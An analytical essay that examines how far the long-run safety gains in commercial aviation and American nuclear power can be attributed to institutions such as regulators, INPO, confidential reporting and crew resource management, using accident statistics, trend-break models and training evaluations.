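# How much of the long-run safety gain in aviation and nuclear power can be credited to particular institutions

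## The two safety records and the problem of assigning credit

A single failure in commercial aviation or nuclear power can kill hundreds of people or force the evacuation of a region, but both industries have much better safety records than they had fifty years ago. Airliners crash far less often per flight than they did in the 1960s. American nuclear plants run for more of the year, and shut down unexpectedly far less often, than they did in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Officials, industry bodies and scholars commonly credit the gains to particular institutions: government regulators, an inspection body that the nuclear industry set up for itself, confidential systems for reporting mistakes, and training that teaches crews to challenge a captain. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence now recommend copying several of them. It is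 hard to tell whether these institutions caused the gains, because a great deal else changed over the same decades.

### The airline record

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as departures or flight hours for aircraft, or years of reactor operation for nuclear plants. The aircraft maker Boeing publishes a yearly count of jet accidents that goes back to 1959. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, a history for the Flight Safety Foundation, gives a rate of more than 35 fatal jet accidents per million departures for that year and fewer than five by 1969. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures for 2025, or about 0.09 per million.

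The rate halved nearly three times in the first ten years of jet travel and nearly six times in the 56 years after that. The early fall came before airlines taught crews to challenge captains and before the United States had its confidential reporting system, so neither can be credited with it. The later fall has been slower but has continued. In Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 was 60 per cent below the rate for the decade before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops. It found one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

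The totals for any one year depend heavily on who is counting. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, defines accidents most broadly, as its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* shows when compared with the other two counts for 2025.

| Who counts | Which flights | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 | 387 |
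| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg, scheduled or not | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| Boeing | Large commercial jets, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese makes | 36 | 3 | 67 on board |

Boeing left out the year's worst crash, Air India 171 at Ahmedabad, because the cause was still undetermined at publication. Including it would have raised the 2025 fatal accident rate by a third. IATA has revised its 2024 rate from 1.13 accidents per million flights, the figure Werfelman quotes, to 1.42, after changing both its accident criteria and its flight counts. IATA also counts accidents that cause more than a million dollars in damage, a threshold it has not adjusted since 2005. As repair prices rise, milder accidents are counted, which hides part of the improvement in safety.

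Single years are therefore a poor guide. ICAO (2025) gives an accident rate of 1.87 per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024, and the rate was 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because the crash of Air India 171 alone killed 260 people. Some of this variation is luck. If the true risk stayed fixed at an average of three fatal jet accidents a year, about one year in twenty would have none and about one in twelve would have six or more. With so few accidents, it could take decades to detect the effect of a reform that cut the risk by a fifth.

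### The nuclear record

Nuclear power has no comparable count, because accidents that damage a reactor core are so rare. Counting deaths does not help either. Fertel (2009), head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that no American commercial plant had injured a member of the public by radiation in over fifty years of operation. That record was perfect both before and after Three Mile Island, so it cannot show an improvement. Analysts therefore rely mainly on two indirect measures.

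A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The average for American nuclear plants was 53.5 per cent in 1973, 56.3 in 1980, 58.0 in 1985, 66.0 in 1990 and 77.4 in 1995, according to the government's Energy Information Administration in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2009). The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute gives slightly different figures for 2018, with 93.4 per cent in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) and 92.3 per cent in *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*.

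A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor by inserting its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Protection systems trigger one automatically when they detect a problem. The median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980. The median was zero in each year from 1998 to 2000, though some plants still had scrams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted about 50 unplanned scrams across roughly 104 reactors in fiscal 2007.

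A reactor can scram only while it is running, so careful comparisons divide scrams by running time. The formula in the *Performance Indicator Data Sheet* from CNSC, the Canadian regulator, multiplies unplanned automatic scrams by 7,000 (the hours in about four fifths of a year) and divides by the hours the reactor was critical, or sustaining its chain reaction. American reactors now run for many more hours than in 1980, so scrams have fallen more steeply per hour of running than per year.

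### Which measures bear on disaster

For a reactor disaster to happen, a fault or error has to start the trouble, and then the systems that should contain it have to fail. The NRC sorts its indicators the same way, with scrams under initiating events and safety system failures under mitigating systems. A fall in scrams means that the backup systems are needed less often, but it isn't evidence about whether they would work when needed.

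Capacity factor is even less directly related to the risk of disaster. Much of the rise came from faster refuelling, and the average refuelling outage is now about a third as long as in the 1990s. A plant that refuels every eighteen months loses about 16 per cent of its possible output if refuelling takes ninety days, but under 6 per cent if it takes thirty. The shorter outage raises capacity factor by about eleven points even if the plant has just as many malfunctions. An owner could even raise the figure by continuing to run a plant with a fault that a more cautious owner would shut it down to repair.

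The Nuclear Energy Institute disputes that output and safety are separate. It argues that a well-run plant is a safe plant, because the maintenance that keeps a pump available for production also keeps it available in an emergency. It also cites NRC risk models in which the risk at a range of representative plants is lower by a factor of three to seven. The maintenance argument is reasonable. The modelled figure is weaker support than it looks, because the modellers obtained it by entering fewer scrams and more reliable equipment. It converts the improvement in those indicators into an estimate of risk, assuming the model is right, so it is not independent evidence that risk fell.

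A plant's count of scrams may also improve for reasons other than safety once its manager's standing depends on that count. Utilities began to define shared performance indicators in 1980 through their own inspection body, INPO. INPO later objected in a letter to the NRC that the regulator was using the indicators to compare plants and put pressure on companies.

The risk of disaster is easier to measure in aviation than in nuclear power, because aviation has had enough disasters to count. But the all-accident rate mostly reflects less serious events. The most common accidents in IATA's count for 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. The number of deaths depends on the size of the aircraft that happened to crash. The fatal accident rate, averaged over several years, is the closest thing in either industry to a direct measure of the risk of disaster.

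### Who claims the credit

Governments are the oldest of the institutions that claim credit for these safety gains. ICAO grew out of a 1944 treaty and sets the standards for international flying. The United States created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958 to write and enforce safety rules for airlines, and the NRC, which licenses and inspects reactors, opened in 1975. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists regulatory changes, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at every site, among the reasons plants run "safer and better". ICAO's Council President, Toshiyuki Onuma, said the 2025 airline figures "reflect ICAO’s leadership of decades of collaboration among States and industry". After 2017 passed without a death on commercial passenger jets, Donald Trump implied that he deserved credit himself, writing, "Since taking office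 I have been very strict on Commercial Aviation."

Clearfield and Tilcsik, a pilot and a management scholar who quote that message, credit good management and design, and think that strictness and technical breakthroughs contributed little. One of their examples is crew resource management, which began in the late 1970s and teaches crews to communicate, share work and speak up when a captain errs. Another is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, created in 1976, which lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence and with some protection from punishment.

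In nuclear power, most of the praise goes to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, and it sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to evaluate each plant. An international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, followed in 1989, after Chernobyl. Fertel told the senators that INPO had had a "profound impact" on how companies run their plants, and cited as proof "the steady improvement in plant performance" since Three Mile Island.

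Most of these claims rest on that reasoning, but it supports every claimant equally well. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), published by the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, shows the same decline as the other aviation bodies do and gives new aircraft technology a leading part in it, alongside regulation, training and a good safety culture. Clearfield and Tilcsik look at much the same decline but play down the role of technology. One would expect to see a steady improvement if any one of these explanations were true, if all of them were, or if none were.

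### What else changed in the same years

The table lists the main developments that could have improved the figures by themselves. The aircraft dates and fatal accident rates come from Airbus, and the rates are the latest ten-year averages for each generation of jet. The account of changes at nuclear plants after 1979 comes mostly from Fertel.

| Date | Industry | What changed | How it could affect the record |
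|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 and 1964 | Airlines | The first jets entered service, then a second generation with better autopilots and automatic throttles | Fatal accidents per million flights: 2.45 for the first generation, 1.11 for the second |
| 1973–1990 | Nuclear | The number of operable reactors rose from 42 to 112, and then growth ended | New plants have teething troubles; older plants and crews have learned from theirs, until parts wear out |
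| Mid-1970s | Airlines | American regulators required devices that warn pilots when the ground is too close | Fewer crews fly a sound aircraft into a hillside |
| 1978 | Airlines | Congress freed airlines to choose their fares and routes | Competition could squeeze maintenance, or could bring in newer aircraft |
| 1979 onwards | Nuclear | The NRC ordered changes to equipment; companies added crews and went from four training simulators in the whole industry to one at every site | Better equipment and more practice reduce errors, whoever inspects the plant |
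| 1980 | Airlines | Third-generation jets brought electronic displays and navigation computers; American regulators let airlines do more pilot training in advanced simulators | Fatal accidents per million flights: 0.14 |
| 1988 | Airlines | Fourth-generation jets brought computerised controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | Fatal accidents per million flights: 0.04 |
| 1990s onwards | Nuclear | Refuelling became faster, and owners closed some weak plants | Both raise the average capacity factor; closures can also lower the average number of scrams |
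| Late 1990s | Nuclear | Several states opened their power markets to competition, and utilities sold plants to specialist companies | An owner who sells at market prices gains directly from each extra hour of running |

Dates can rule out some explanations. Unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Power market reform mostly came later, so it cannot have caused that fall, although it may well have contributed to the later rise in output. Other explanations are harder to separate from the institutions. When a regulator orders airlines to install a warning device and crashes then decline, some of the credit could go to the rule, the device and the engineer who invented it.

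### The counterfactual and four ways to estimate it

Crediting an institution with a safety gain means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the institution. Nobody can observe that second history, called the counterfactual, so every method in this field relies on a substitute for it. Every method is also open to confounders, which are other factors that changed at the same time, or that differ between the groups being compared, and could explain the same improvement.

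The simplest stand-in is the institution's own past. A researcher extends the earlier trend forward and looks for a trend break, a change in level or slope at the date of the reform beyond what the earlier trend predicts. This test misleads when another change happens at the same time or when the reform works slowly, and the capacity factor illustrates both problems. It rose by 0.4 percentage points a year from 1973 to 1980, 0.3 from 1980 to 1985, 1.6 from 1985 to 1990, and 2.3 from 1990 to 1995. The trend did not break upward when INPO opened. But 25 more reactors joined the fleet between 1980 and 1985, and plants were also making changes the NRC had ordered, which could have hidden an early benefit from INPO. The acceleration after 1985 might be INPO's delayed effect or the result of crews learning to run young plants.

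Comparing safety before and after a reform can also mislead when the reform follows a disaster, as it often does. Unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones through chance alone, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If an institution is founded after a terrible year, the safety record will probably improve whatever the institution does.

A comparison group of operators not subject to the reform avoids some of these problems, but it misleads when those operators already differed in ways that affect safety. In 2025, airlines on IATA's audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. Aircraft type may explain part of this gap. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) notes that the unaudited airlines fly mainly turboprops, and that turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets.

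IATA's rates limit how much of the gap the type of aircraft could explain. They imply about 8.2 million flights by unaudited airlines and about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide, so turboprops made at most 45 per cent of the unaudited flights. If they made exactly that share, and each type of aircraft had its world average accident rate, the unaudited airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights, close to the actual 2.55, even if the audit had no effect. The true contribution of aircraft type is smaller, because IATA's own members fly some of the turboprops and have only 1.08 accidents per million flights with them. The rest of the gap cannot all be credited to the audit either. An airline has to meet the audit's standards to join the registry, so the registry would contain safer airlines even if the audit had not improved any of them.

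Difference in differences combines the two approaches. The researcher subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the reformed group over the same period. Suppose that airlines with a new training course go from 10 accidents per million flights to 6, while airlines without it go from 9 to 7. The trained airlines' rate fell by 4, but 2 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the course is a reduction of 2 accidents per million flights. The method's main advantage is that fixed differences between the groups cancel out. The estimate is misleading if the two groups' accident rates would have changed by different amounts without the reform. It also understates the benefit if the lessons spread to the untrained airlines, because they then improve as well.

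Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, and the industry created it for all of them at once, so there is no American group without it to compare. The remaining possibility is to compare countries that had such an institution with countries that did not, or countries that had stronger and weaker forms of it. Aviation offers more countries to compare than nuclear power does, and ICAO scores each state on how much of the required safety oversight it has in place. The world average was 69 per cent in 2025.

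Comparisons across countries mislead because states with good oversight tend to have other safety advantages too. African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights over 2021–2025, about fifty times the North Asian rate of 0.18, but oversight is only one of many differences between the two regions. Airports and incomes also differ, and most of the African carriers' accidents in 2025 involved turboprops. The causes of accidents are also less well documented in Africa, where states had completed only 19 per cent of the accident investigation reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, compared with 78 per cent in North America.

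## Airline accident rates before and after the reforms

The most direct test of the airline reforms is to look for a break in the accident-rate trend when each one began. Confidential reporting started in 1976, the first courses in crew resource management in about 1980, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1998. The team is a joint body of the American government and the aviation industry that identifies the most common causes of crashes and agrees on remedies.

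### The American record to 1996

In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) compiled the safety record of American airlines from 1950 to 1996 to find out whether the 1978 deregulation of fares and routes had harmed safety. His data also span the first two reforms. He calculated the average yearly change in each decade, using five-year averages at the turn of each decade so that one bad year would not distort the result.

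| Decade | Accidents per departure, change per year | Fatal accidents per departure, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% |
| 1990s (to 1996) | +0.8% | −13.4% |

The accident rate fell through the 1960s and 1970s and then levelled out. Savage fitted a trend to 1960–78 and extended it to 1996, and the actual rate ended well above that trend. The trend therefore did change close to 1976 and 1980, but the decline slowed instead of speeding up. Nobody believes that confidential reporting and crew training made flying more dangerous, though a naive reading of the data would imply it.

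Savage attributes the plateau to slower technological progress. Jets and better air traffic control had driven the earlier gains, but the equipment changed little between 1980 and 1996, when Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the mainstay of the domestic fleet.

If he is right, the years after 1980 are an unusually good test of training and reporting, because the main rival explanation was missing. A large benefit should have lowered the accident rate, but the rate stayed flat. Other conditions were getting worse, however. Departures rose by 44 per cent between 1978 and 1987. The government dismissed most of its air traffic controllers after an illegal strike in 1981. The number of federal inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. Better crews may have offset these pressures, so the flat rate could conceal a real benefit.

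Scheduled airlines had 0.44 fatal accidents per million flight hours in both 1975–80 and 1981–91, but only 0.23 in 1992–96. These rates are calculated from counts in *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator.

The two identical figures are weak evidence that nothing changed, because they rest on only 16 and 44 accidents. With counts that small, the usual margin of error runs from a 43 per cent fall in the underlying risk to a 78 per cent rise. The drop after 1991 might be the delayed effect of training that took a decade to spread, or it might partly reflect an unlucky 1989, when scheduled airlines had eight fatal accidents.

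### The drop around 2000

The joint safety team looks better on this test. The table shows accident rates per million departures. The worldwide rates, which the Flight Safety Foundation calculated and FlightGlobal published, cover serious accidents to Western-built jets, whether or not anyone died. The American rates are calculated from the NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008* and leave out the four hijacked flights of September 2001.

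| Period | World: serious accidents, Western-built jets | US airlines: fatal accidents | US airlines: all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 2.82 |
| 1995–99 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 4.52 |
| 2000–04 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 4.10 |
| 2005–09 (US: to 2008) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 2.96 |

The world accident rate fell by 20 per cent between the early and late 1990s, by 45 per cent around 2000, and then by only 5 per cent. FlightGlobal credits the large drop to the safety team and its European counterpart, but also to devices that warn pilots of high ground, better cockpit displays that crews had by then learned to use, and the audits of national regulators that ICAO began in 1999. Because all of these arrived or matured within a few years of each other, the size and timing of the drop do not show how much each contributed.

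American fatal accidents fell in similar proportions, and the fall was well under way before the team existed. But the rate for all American accidents rose by 60 per cent in the late 1990s and stayed high until 2003. By that measure, safety got worse just before the team started work and took five years to recover.

In March 1997 the airline category was expanded to include aircraft with 10 or more seats that had previously flown under the rules for commuter carriers. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* warns that this makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. The change cannot explain the whole rise, which began in 1995. It also does not explain the fall in fatal accidents, because the added commuter flights had a higher fatal accident rate than the flights already in the category.

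FlightGlobal saw almost no progress in 2000–09 and doubted that accident rates would ever again fall as fast as they had around 2000. Savage had described the industry of the late 1990s as still looking for a "silver bullet". *Background*, an undated paper by the regulator Transport Canada, also reported that the accident rate had levelled off. It argued that airlines should adopt formal systems for managing safety because technology had little more to offer.

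But the decline resumed both times. According to NTSB figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, the fatal accident rate of American airlines fell 80 per cent, from 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983–2000 to 0.006 in 2001–17. Boeing's worldwide fatal accident rate also kept falling. A flat stretch of ten or fifteen years can evidently occur within a long decline, so it is weak evidence that the sources of improvement have run out.

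### Why the death rate fell more steadily

The plateaus disappear when the rate is based on passengers instead of aircraft. Arnold Barnett, a management scholar at MIT, calculates deaths per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide. He and Jan Reig Torra extended the series to 2022, and MIT News reported the results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | One death per | Average fall in risk per year since the previous period |
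|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 7% |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7% |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 10% |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the midpoints of the periods. The risk roughly halved every decade, including the years in which Savage found a flat accident rate in the United States and FlightGlobal found a flat rate worldwide.

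The series differ partly because deaths per boarding are the product of the accident rate, the share of passengers who die in an average accident, and the number of passengers on the aircraft that crash relative to the average flight. Either of the last two can fall while crashes stay just as frequent. Savage reports that an average American accident killed 80 per cent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 per cent by the mid-1990s. In *Airline Safety*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Barnett noted that aircraft with passenger deaths in 2008–17 carried an average of 62 passengers, while scheduled flights in general averaged 102.

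The death rate Savage calculated also kept falling after 1980, at least until five very deadly crashes in 1994–96. But he measured deaths per passenger mile, and because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing, longer trips lower that rate without making any flight safer. The average American journey grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978, enough on its own to cut the rate by about a sixth.

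Geography also explains some of the disagreement. Barnett's series covers the whole world, and MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* quotes him as saying that China and Eastern Europe made the most conspicuous gains in 2008–17. In that decade China had one death per 79.6 million boardings, against one per 7.4 million in the other countries at a similar stage of development. When a country that safe carries a growing share of the world's passengers, the world average improves even if no other country becomes safer. An American reporting system does not obviously explain either the regional gains or this shift in the average.

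Ten-year averages smooth out large swings between years. Twelve people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018. A single crash in China in 2022 killed 123 of the 153 passengers who died in the two safest groups of countries between 2018 and 2022. For this reason, Barnett calls tests based on the number of deaths "all but useless". His series also begins in 1968–77, so it has no earlier trend to compare with what followed the reforms of 1976 and 1980.

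Barnett acknowledges that he measured the decline without explaining it, although he has suggested that collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American government agencies all contributed. A fall of about 7 per cent a year for half a century is what one would expect from a long succession of modest improvements, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to identify.

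### A formal test for a bend

Statisticians look for a trend break with a model of yearly counts. They usually treat the number of accidents in a year as a Poisson variable, the standard description of rare events that happen independently of each other. Write μ for the number expected in year t, E for the exposure that year (departures, say), and T for the year of the reform. D is 0 before the reform and 1 from then on. The model is

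log μ = log E + a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here a sets the starting level and b is the trend before the reform. The level term, c, measures a sudden change at the reform, so a value of −0.36 means that the accident rate immediately drops by 30 per cent. The slope term, d, measures a change in the yearly rate of improvement, which is the more plausible effect of training that spreads slowly from airline to airline. If a reform has no effect, c and d are both zero.

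The result can depend heavily on where the series starts, as the NTSB's figures for 1989–2008 show. American airlines had 42 fatal accidents in the nine years before 1998 and 20 in the eleven years from then on, again leaving out the hijackings. The rate per departure fell by 70 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the joint safety team was responsible, because the rate was already falling before 1998. A trend fitted to 1989–97 and extended forward predicts about 17 fatal accidents for 1998–2008, slightly fewer than actually happened.

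The team's apparent effect depends on whether the trend starts in 1989 or 1990. Airlines had 11 fatal accidents in 1989, nine years before the reform, and the earlier decline looks much gentler without that year. Starting in 1990 raises the prediction for 1998–2008 to about 34 accidents. The actual 20 would then be 41 per cent below trend, and the team would appear to have prevented about two accidents in every five. With 1989 included, it appears to have achieved nothing. Neither prediction is precise, and the margin of error on the prediction that includes 1989 runs from about 5 accidents to about 55.

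### How much data the test needs

Suppose that a country's airlines average 3 fatal accidents a year, close to the American figure of 3.4 for scheduled services in 1975–96, and that a reform really does cut the risk by 30 per cent, to 2.1 a year. The usual standard for a well-designed study is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the rate is otherwise constant, the number of years needed on each side of the reform is approximately

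(1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 + 2.1) ÷ (3 − 2.1)² ≈ 49

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards just given. Forty-nine years before and after 1980 would run from 1931 to 2029, and aircraft changed greatly in that time. Allowing for an existing trend roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 200 years on each side, because a sudden drop and a steady decline are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

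Counting all accidents, not just fatal ones, makes a reform's effect much easier to detect. American scheduled airlines had about 23 accidents a year in 1975–96, and at that rate six or seven years of data on each side of a reform would be enough to detect a 30 per cent cut if there were no trend. But most of those accidents were not the kind that kill people, and a reform that prevents fatal crashes might leave the total almost unchanged.

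By the same arithmetic, failing to find a break is weak evidence that a reform had no effect. With twenty years of fatal accidents before and after the reform and no trend, the test would detect a true 30 per cent cut only 43 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought a 30 per cent cut and no effect equally likely should, if the test finds no break, raise the probability of no effect from 50 to about 63 per cent.

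The test would detect a halving of the risk much more often, 89 per cent of the time, so a failure to detect one would raise the same person's belief in no effect to about 90 per cent. That falls to about 60 per cent once the test also has to estimate a trend. The flat American record after 1980 is therefore some evidence against the idea that reporting or crew training quickly halved the risk, but almost none against the idea that they cut it by a fifth.

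### Effects too small to bend the line

The 1978 deregulation of American airlines is a useful check on this reasoning, because economists tested its effect on safety both by looking for a break in the accident trend and by comparing airlines with one another. Accidents had already been declining for decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes deregulation look like a safety measure. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, published averages of 6.3 fatal accidents a year under regulation and 3.8 afterwards, a fall of 40 per cent.

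Formal tests found no change in the trend after 1978. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, and Kanafani and Keeler, in a separate study, reached this result with models that allowed the slope to change, and Savage confirmed it when he repeated both analyses with data to 1996. Rose's later survey of the research, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), treated the improvement in safety as continuing and suggested that intense interest from the public, the press and academics might ultimately explain it.

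Comparisons between airlines did find harm from deregulation. In *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. On the established American airlines it was about one in eleven million in 1977–86, a quarter of the risk in the early 1970s. On the new jet airlines that deregulation had let into the market, it was twelve times as high in 1979–86. Most of the new airlines had no passenger deaths, so a few crashes account for the difference, but the difference was statistically significant and cut the recent gain in domestic jet safety by nearly half. Air travel still became safer overall, which is why no break appeared in the total.

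Rose's 1990 study also compared 35 airlines over 1957–86. She found that when an airline's profit margin fell from average to one standard deviation below, its accident rate the following year was about 7.5 per cent higher. The result was only weakly significant and did not hold for large airlines. Savage points out that three quarters of her data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have been quicker to buy safer jets.

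Savage added up the effects of new airlines, financial pressure and the switch of some routes to commuter aircraft, and estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year. He also estimated that it saved 200 to 300 lives a year by drawing people out of their cars. About 110 passengers a year were dying in American crashes, so the extra deaths were roughly a tenth of the total. With 3 fatal accidents a year, detecting a 10 per cent change would take about 500 years of data both before and after deregulation. Savage's estimate is crude, but if it is anywhere near right, deregulation's effect on air safety was too small for any trend test to detect.

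The same caution applies to a well-known claim that safety regulation does not work, which would be a mistake to cite as a finding about airlines. Crandall and Winston (2008) wrote in *Airlines are Safer than Ever*, a Brookings Institution opinion article, that in reviewing the evidence they "could not find any discernible improvement in safety" associated with the rules of several federal agencies. The agencies they name regulate consumer products, road vehicles, workplaces and mines. They add "among others" but do not name the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the article presents no statistical test of FAA rules.

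Their case against the FAA is that airlines know far more than the regulator about the condition of their aircraft, can act on problems sooner, and lose business when they crash. Their examples are Air Florida, which went out of business after one of its jets fell into the Potomac River, and ValuJet, which had to re-emerge as AirTran after a crash in the Everglades. The incentive is surely real, but both airlines suffered these consequences only after people had died, and ValuJet's successor kept flying. In the 1980s, passengers were already avoiding airlines that crashed, yet the accident rate was flat, so this pressure doesn't by itself explain why fatal accidents became so much rarer after 2000.

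Savage offers more relevant evidence, the fall in inspectors per airline after 1978. The FAA admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone while it certified new carriers, yet accident figures for those years were not unusual. This might mean that inspections matter little, that well-maintained aircraft and well-trained crews stay safe for some years after supervision lapses, or that the country was lucky. Savage thinks the question can probably never be settled.

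### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

A single crash can change these series a great deal. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports that no one died on board a scheduled American airline in 2024. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The collision adds one to a count of fatal accidents, but it adds more to a count of American airline deaths than several ordinary years combined.

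ICAO counted four fatal accidents worldwide in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but it counted more deaths. The drop in accidents could be due to chance. If the risk had been identical in both years, fourteen accidents would still divide at least this unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%* (Popov, 2026) gives a record 5 billion passengers for 2025, so the year's 387 deaths come to roughly one per 13 million boardings.

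If the risk had kept halving every ten years from Barnett's 2018–22 figure, it would have been about one death per 19 million passenger boardings in 2025. Without the Air India crash, the actual rate would have been one per 39 million. The comparison makes 2025 look slightly worse than it was, because ICAO's total includes crew and people on the ground, while Barnett counts only passengers. Even allowing for this difference, that one crash determines whether 2025 was much worse or much better than the long-run trend.

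The record for 2026 is incomplete. Fakty's *Авіакатастрофи 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian summary published in June, cites an Aviation Safety Network count of 73 accidents and 143 deaths. The deadliest crash it describes, which airline statistics leave out, killed 69 people on a Colombian military transport. The two deadliest crashes on its list that airline statistics might include killed 15 people in Colombia in January and 14 in South Sudan in April.

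## Crew resource management

American airlines began to teach crew resource management in the early 1980s, just as their accident rate stopped falling. The overall rate is a poor guide to whether the training worked. The training's effects on crews, and on the particular kinds of accident it should prevent, are more informative.

### The crashes and the courses

In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had begun his take-off without clearance. His first officer and flight engineer had doubts but did not press them. *The Tenerife moment in health professions’ education*, an article on medical training, describes crew resource management as perhaps the most important result of the crash.

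In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The NTSB criticised the captain for not accepting input from junior crew members, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces the American courses to a NASA workshop held in 1979. Researchers there argued that the human errors behind most crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United launched the first comprehensive American course in 1981, modelled on seminars for corporate managers, and had pilots diagnose their own managerial style. In one popular exercise of the period, trainees ranked the supplies they would need if lost on the Moon. Some pilots objected to the courses, calling them "charm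 school".

From the mid-1980s, courses such as Delta's dealt more directly with flying, covering briefings, stress, decision-making and keeping track of the aircraft's situation. In the early 1990s airlines added lessons on cockpit automation and extended the training to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. Helmreich and his co-authors feared that this breadth had obscured the training's purpose. When they asked crews what it was for, crews typically said that it helped people work together better and did not mention preventing errors.

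They proposed a version that treats error as inevitable and teaches crews to avoid it, catch it or limit its consequences. Suppose that entering a wrong position into the navigation computer would send the aircraft into a mountain. A careful briefing on the approach makes the mistake less likely. A colleague who checks the entry before the computer uses it can catch the mistake. If both defences fail, a crew that keeps monitoring its position can still turn away in time.

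From 1990, the FAA encouraged crew resource management by letting airlines design their own pilot training if they included it for every crew. It later required all airlines to have the training in place by March 1998, according to GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors. For about seventeen years before that deadline, only some American airlines had the training, and their courses differed a great deal.

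### From the classroom to the accident rate

Most evaluations follow a four-level scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, a specialist in workplace training, set out in 1976. The levels are whether trainees like the course, whether they learn from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the result it wanted. Crediting the training with fewer crashes requires evidence at the fourth level, or good reason to think that changes in behaviour reduce crashes.

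Three reviews cover much of the research. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviews 58 published accounts of the training in aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) adds 28 more and includes medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) statistically combines the results of 16 studies.

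| Level | Salas, 2001 (58 accounts) | Salas, 2006 (28 accounts) | O'Connor, 2008 (16 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Generally positive | Generally positive | Average of 4 on a 5-point scale |
| Learning | Improved | Mixed | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge |
| Behaviour | Improved | Mixed | Large effect |
| Safety | Could not tell | Could not tell | Not analysed |

Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For comparison, *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found that workplace training in general had an average effect of 0.62 on behaviour and, from 26 estimates, the same effect on organisational results. Organisational results can evidently be measured in many workplaces, but airlines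 crash too rarely for the same approach to work well.

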